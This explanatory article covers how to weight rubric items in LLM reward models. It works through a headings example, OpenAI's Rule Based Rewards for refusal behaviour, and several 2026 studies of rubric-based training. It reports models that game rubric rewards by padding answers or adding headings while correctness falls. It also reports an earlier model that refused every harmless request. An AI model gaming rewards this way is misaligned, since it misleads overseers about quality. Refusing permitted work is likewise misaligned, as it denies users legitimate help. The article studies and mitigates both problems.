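### A formatting item that predicts quality

Suppose half of a model's medical answers explain the cause of a symptom correctly. Experts give the correct answers 10 points and the others 0, regardless of layout. The rubric has two items, "explains the cause correctly" and "uses headings". The LLM judge is right about the explanation 80% of the time and always right about headings. Before training, 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the incorrect ones have headings, perhaps because the model organises its answers better on subjects it knows well.

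If the judge's errors are unrelated to the headings, each item score has a variance of 0.25, a covariance of 0.09 with the other item and a covariance of 0.15 with correctness. Least squares therefore gives both items the same weight:

$$w = \frac{10 \times 0.15}{0.25 + 0.09} = 4.4$$

The fitted weights are right for prediction but badly wrong as a training reward. The rubric ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 90% of the time with both items and 80% with the explanation item alone, counting ties as half. A test on held-out labels would therefore support keeping the headings item.

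| Change to an answer | Average gain in rubric score | Gain in experts' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Add headings | 4.4 | 0 |
| Correct the explanation | 2.6 | 10 |

Correcting an explanation gains only 2.6 points because the judge credits 80% of correct explanations and 20% of incorrect ones. Adding headings gains more and is much easier to learn. If the model starts adding them to every answer and changes nothing else, its average rubric score rises from 5.0 to 7.2, while the experts' average rating stays at 5.0. The rubric also becomes worse at ranking the answers, because headings no longer distinguish the correct ones. Clipping extreme item scores, as Fan and colleagues did, wouldn't help, because a score of 1 for having headings isn't extreme.

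### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used fitted rubric weights to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Under their written policy, the chatbot should respond to each request with a brief apology and refusal, a more sympathetic refusal if the user mentions self-harm, or full compliance.

Mu and colleagues used yes-or-no statements as rubric items, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and called them propositions. A language model, the grader, estimated the probability that each proposition was true. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to refine the grader's instructions. Their largest grader matched 93.6% of the labels on average, and their smallest matched 43.8%. They also combined the probabilities to estimate which of five classes a response belonged to, from ideal to disallowed.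 Together, the proposition and class estimates gave 18 to 23 features for each type of response.

The rubric score was added to an existing reward model $R_{\text{rm}}$, which they had trained on people's preferences for helpful answers:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i \, \phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $p$ is the prompt, $c$ the response and $\phi_i$ the value of feature $i$. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of deliberately different quality. For a dangerous request, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgmental tone, and an answer with the forbidden content. The policy determined their ranking. Mu and colleagues then fitted the weights with a hinge loss on the total reward, which is the sum of both scores. This loss penalizes any pair in which the better response leads by less than 1 point. The fit takes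 a couple of minutes on a laptop, so a developer can revise the policy and refit quickly.

The weights depend on how the existing reward model scores the answers. If it scores a harmful answer 3 points above a polite refusal, the rubric has to score the refusal 4 points above the harmful answer to avoid a loss. If it already scores the refusal 2 points higher, the rubric doesn't need to add anything. A large weight can therefore reflect a large opposing score gap in the reward model rather than the importance of the item.

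The target in this fit is an ordering of responses that follows from written rules, not from preferences or outcomes. With the largest grader, the fitted reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one in only 0.3% to 1.5% of held-out comparisons. These error rates show that the weights implement the policy, but they could be just as low for a bad policy. Mu and colleagues also used the propositions to check that the synthetic responses had the intended faults, so the propositions partly determined the data used to fit their weights. That is acceptable for enforcing a policy, but the fit can't show whether the policy gives each fault the right importance.

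#### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared three large models. They trained one only on helpfulness data, another also on human safety labels, and the third with the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which model produced each one. The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of the other two figures.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
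|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-based reward clearly led to fewer unnecessary refusals than the human labels did. The rule-based model's lead in F1 over the model trained only for helpfulness could be chance, but in a test on unsafe requests from real users, 96.0% of its responses were free of disallowed content, compared with 69.3% for the helpfulness-only model. That test used the same propositions as the reward, though two other safety classifiers also ranked the rule-based model well above the helpfulness-only one. F1 treats harmful responses and unnecessary refusals as equally serious, so someone who considers harmful responses much worse might choose the model trained on human labels.

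An earlier model trained on the human labels had refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had ranked too few such refusals as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add bad refusals to the data by hand. Synthetic comparisons make this problem easier to prevent, because a developer can include faults that the current model rarely shows but might learn.

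#### Fitted and hand-set weights

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave ideal responses 1, acceptable ones with flaws in style 1/3, unacceptable or illogical ones −1/3, and disallowed ones −1. In a second version, they multiplied these weights by 10. The table shows results for medium-sized models. (The paper's own table appears to have the headings for safety and over-refusal the wrong way round, judging by its text and other results.)

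| Weights | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% | 94.1% |
| Hand-set | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% | 93.1% |
| Hand-set, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% | 92.9% |

The differences in F1 are about the size of their standard errors, so fitting didn't clearly improve the overall result. It reduced unnecessary refusals and made refusals better written, but also made the model somewhat less safe. The hand-set weights were smaller, and probably too small to outweigh the existing reward model's preferences about style. Much of the benefit of fitting may have come from getting the size of the weights right relative to that model. The hand-set weights were also evenly spaced numbers for five classes, so fitting wasn't tested against the best weights an expert could set.

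### How models exploit rubric rewards

More recent studies have followed models through training to see whether better rubric scores mean better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific rubrics, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three leading models from different companies graded the same answers on the same items. Mahmoud and colleagues took the items that the training judge had just begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three graders rejected.

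With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak judge made about seven times as many. They credited answers that met only part of a requirement, left it implicit, or made a related but different point.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the three graders preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

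This may be because items that reward an answer for including something held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that require the judge to check facts or confirm that a fault is absent held only 8.6%. Mahmoud and colleagues call this link a correlation, since they didn't change the weights and train again. Fitting the weights to the original model's answers might not have helped, because if its more complete answers were usually better, the fit would also have rewarded completeness. Changing the weights also can't penalise a fault that no rubric item covers.

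The study also shows that a developer can easily choose a check that isn't independent. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench, even though graders without a rubric preferred the original model. HealthBench is itself a rubric, and items that reward a response for including something make up 76.1% of its weight.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with a different small model. On hard HealthBench questions, the training judge's scores kept rising, to 72%, while a stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores fell by about 22 points from their peak.

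To remedy this, they left out a random selection of items at each step, the same ones for every answer to a prompt. Dropping about half the items raised late-training scores from the stronger judge by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. Random dropping leaves the items' relative weights unchanged on average, so better weights can't explain the gain. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that a trick for satisfying one item is harder to learn when it isn't rewarded at every step, but they don't claim to have shown this.

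Both studies come from Scale AI, use language models as the better judges, and have only one training run per condition, but both found that scores can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more controlled test. They planted known biases in a judge so that they could identify when a model begins to exploit them. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by repairing defects in the rubric before training starts.

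### Weights that change during training

Some methods adjust the weights during training. Most of them respond to the way group-based training compares each answer's reward only with those of other answers to the same prompt. An item that all the answers meet, or that none of them meets, has no effect, whatever its weight. In a medical training run reported in *RuACT* (2026), this was true of 61% of the item checks, with all the answers meeting the item in 36% and none meeting it in 25%.

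#### Weights based on differences between answers

One response is to move weight to the items on which the current answers differ. POW3R, which does this, has had mixed results. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, it scored 0.9 points higher than ordinary training, and a similar method in *RuACT* gained 0.2 points with one model and 0.8 with another. But in Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical test, POW3R scored 27.0% late in training, while ordinary training scored 28.2%. Their best scores during training were almost the same, so POW3R fell behind later. The runs in *RuACT* lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too short for such a gap to appear.

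Weights based on the spread of an item's scores can favour items that don't separate good answers from bad ones. Suppose half the current answers have headings, which are unrelated to success, and a quarter give the right dose, which guarantees it. The headings item has a standard deviation of 0.50 and the dose item 0.43, so the headings item would get more weight.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, combine weights based on spread with stored weights, which a language model assigned when it wrote the rubric. For each prompt, a judge compares every two of eight answers on each item. This gives each answer a win rate for each item. The weight derived from the current answers is then

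$$a_k \propto \sigma_k \sum_{l \neq k} (1 - \rho_{kl})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rescaled win rates on item $k$ and $\rho_{kl}$ is their correlation with those on item $l$. An item gets more weight if the answers differ on it and it doesn't duplicate other items. The final weights are $\alpha a + \beta p$, where $p$ contains the stored weights, both sets add up to 1, and

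$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta} = \frac{(p \cdot p)\,\lvert a \cdot a - a \cdot p \rvert}{(a \cdot a)\,\lvert p \cdot p - a \cdot p \rvert}$$

This formula usually gives the larger share to whichever set of weights is more uneven. Suppose the stored weights for three items are 33%, 50% and 17%, and the weights from the current answers are 60%, 30% and 10%. The formula gives the weights from the current answers a 78% share, so the combined weights are 54%, 34% and 11%. The item with the largest stored weight is now second, although the calculation used no evidence about quality.

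The combined weights nevertheless produced a better model, averaging 63.0 on four benchmarks compared with 60.2 for the stored weights alone. But the same language model judged the answers in training and on the benchmarks, so the trained model may simply have learned more of that judge's preferences. The method also replaces the weighted sum with a formula based on each answer's distance from the best and worst results in the group. When the same combined weights were used in an ordinary weighted sum, the average was 59.8.

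#### Rubrics trained on verified success

*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* adjusts rubrics according to whether they predict success. An agent splits a task into subtasks and writes a weighted rubric for each one before work on it begins. The rubric score is the reward for that subtask. Because the same network writes the rubrics and does the work, rewarding it for high scores could teach it to write rubrics that are easy to satisfy.

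The method prevents this by training the network to write rubrics using several attempts at the same subtask, some successful and some not. It again uses hinge loss, so each successful attempt has to outscore each failed one by a set margin. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't reduce the loss, so making a rubric easier doesn't help unless the rubric also separates successful attempts from failed ones. Training alternates between the two skills, with two updates to rubric writing for every 16 to problem solving, so the rubrics keep adapting to the agent's latest attempts.

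In a crafting game, training the rubrics raised the share of tasks completed from 72.3% to 74.8%. In a text-based game that required coordination, the share rose from 51.1% to 60.3%. When the researchers also rewarded rubrics for spreading the scores widely, success in the crafting game fell to 65.8%. They point out that reversing the ranking doesn't change the spread, so the spread can't show whether the successful attempts got the higher scores.

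These results support adjusting rubrics based on success, but they concern whole rubrics and don't show the effect of the weights alone. In both games, programs checked whether whole tasks succeeded. A program also checked the subtasks in the crafting game, but a language model judged them in the other game, and its errors could have passed into the rubrics.

### Refitting and deciding when to stop

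A developer with a fixed rubric can apply the same principle by collecting new labels as the model changes:

1. Before training, choose a measure of quality that doesn't use the rubric, such as experts' blind comparisons of whole answers or a recorded outcome. Never use it as a reward.
2. Train for a limited number of steps and save the model. Have experts compare some of its answers with the previous version's, and some with each other.
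3. Fit the weights again to the comparisons between new answers, with the old weights as the default for shrinkage.
4. Compare the old and new weights, and find out why any large change occurred.
5. Continue only if the independent measure has improved along with the rubric score.

Step 3 can fail for the items that the model has learned to exploit. Once every answer has headings, new labels contain no information about the weight of headings. The developer can fix this by removing the headings from a random half of the answers before the experts see them. In the earlier example, headings would then be unrelated to correctness. A fit to the new ratings would give headings a weight of 0 and the explanation item a weight of 6.0, compared with 4.4 each before training.

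The comparison in step 4 should use the relative sizes of the Bradley-Terry weights, because all the weights shrink if the trained model's answers are more alike and the experts choose between them less consistently. Regularizing the new weights towards the old ones can hide a real change.

A lower weight can have several causes, each with a different remedy. If experts find that the LLM judge now gives undeserved credit, the developer should improve the judge or rewrite the item. If the credit is deserved but the experts don't value it, the new weight is better than the old one. If the experts reject answers that score well on every item, the rubric is probably missing an item, so the developer should read those answers before changing any weights.

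Step 5 needs enough comparisons to detect a decline. With 200 comparisons between two versions, the new version's share of wins has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so several small losses in a row could go unnoticed. Also comparing each version with the original model makes a gradual decline easier to see. In Yang, Guo and colleagues' medical run, stopping near training step 240 would have kept a score of 31.2% from the stronger judge, compared with an average of 28.2% between steps 400 and 600.

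Between rounds of labelling, a developer can use a warning sign from Mahmoud and colleagues that needs no new labels. The model writes answers with the rubric in its instructions, and the developer calculates the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the three graders' rubric scores peaked. But those graders were using the rubric, so a developer may not be able to tell from the gap that the rubric rewards the wrong things.

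If the rubric score and the independent measure diverge, the developer should resume training with the corrected rubric from the last version that both measures supported, not the latest one. This is because setting the weight on headings to 0 stops rewarding them but doesn't penalise a model that already adds them to every answer.
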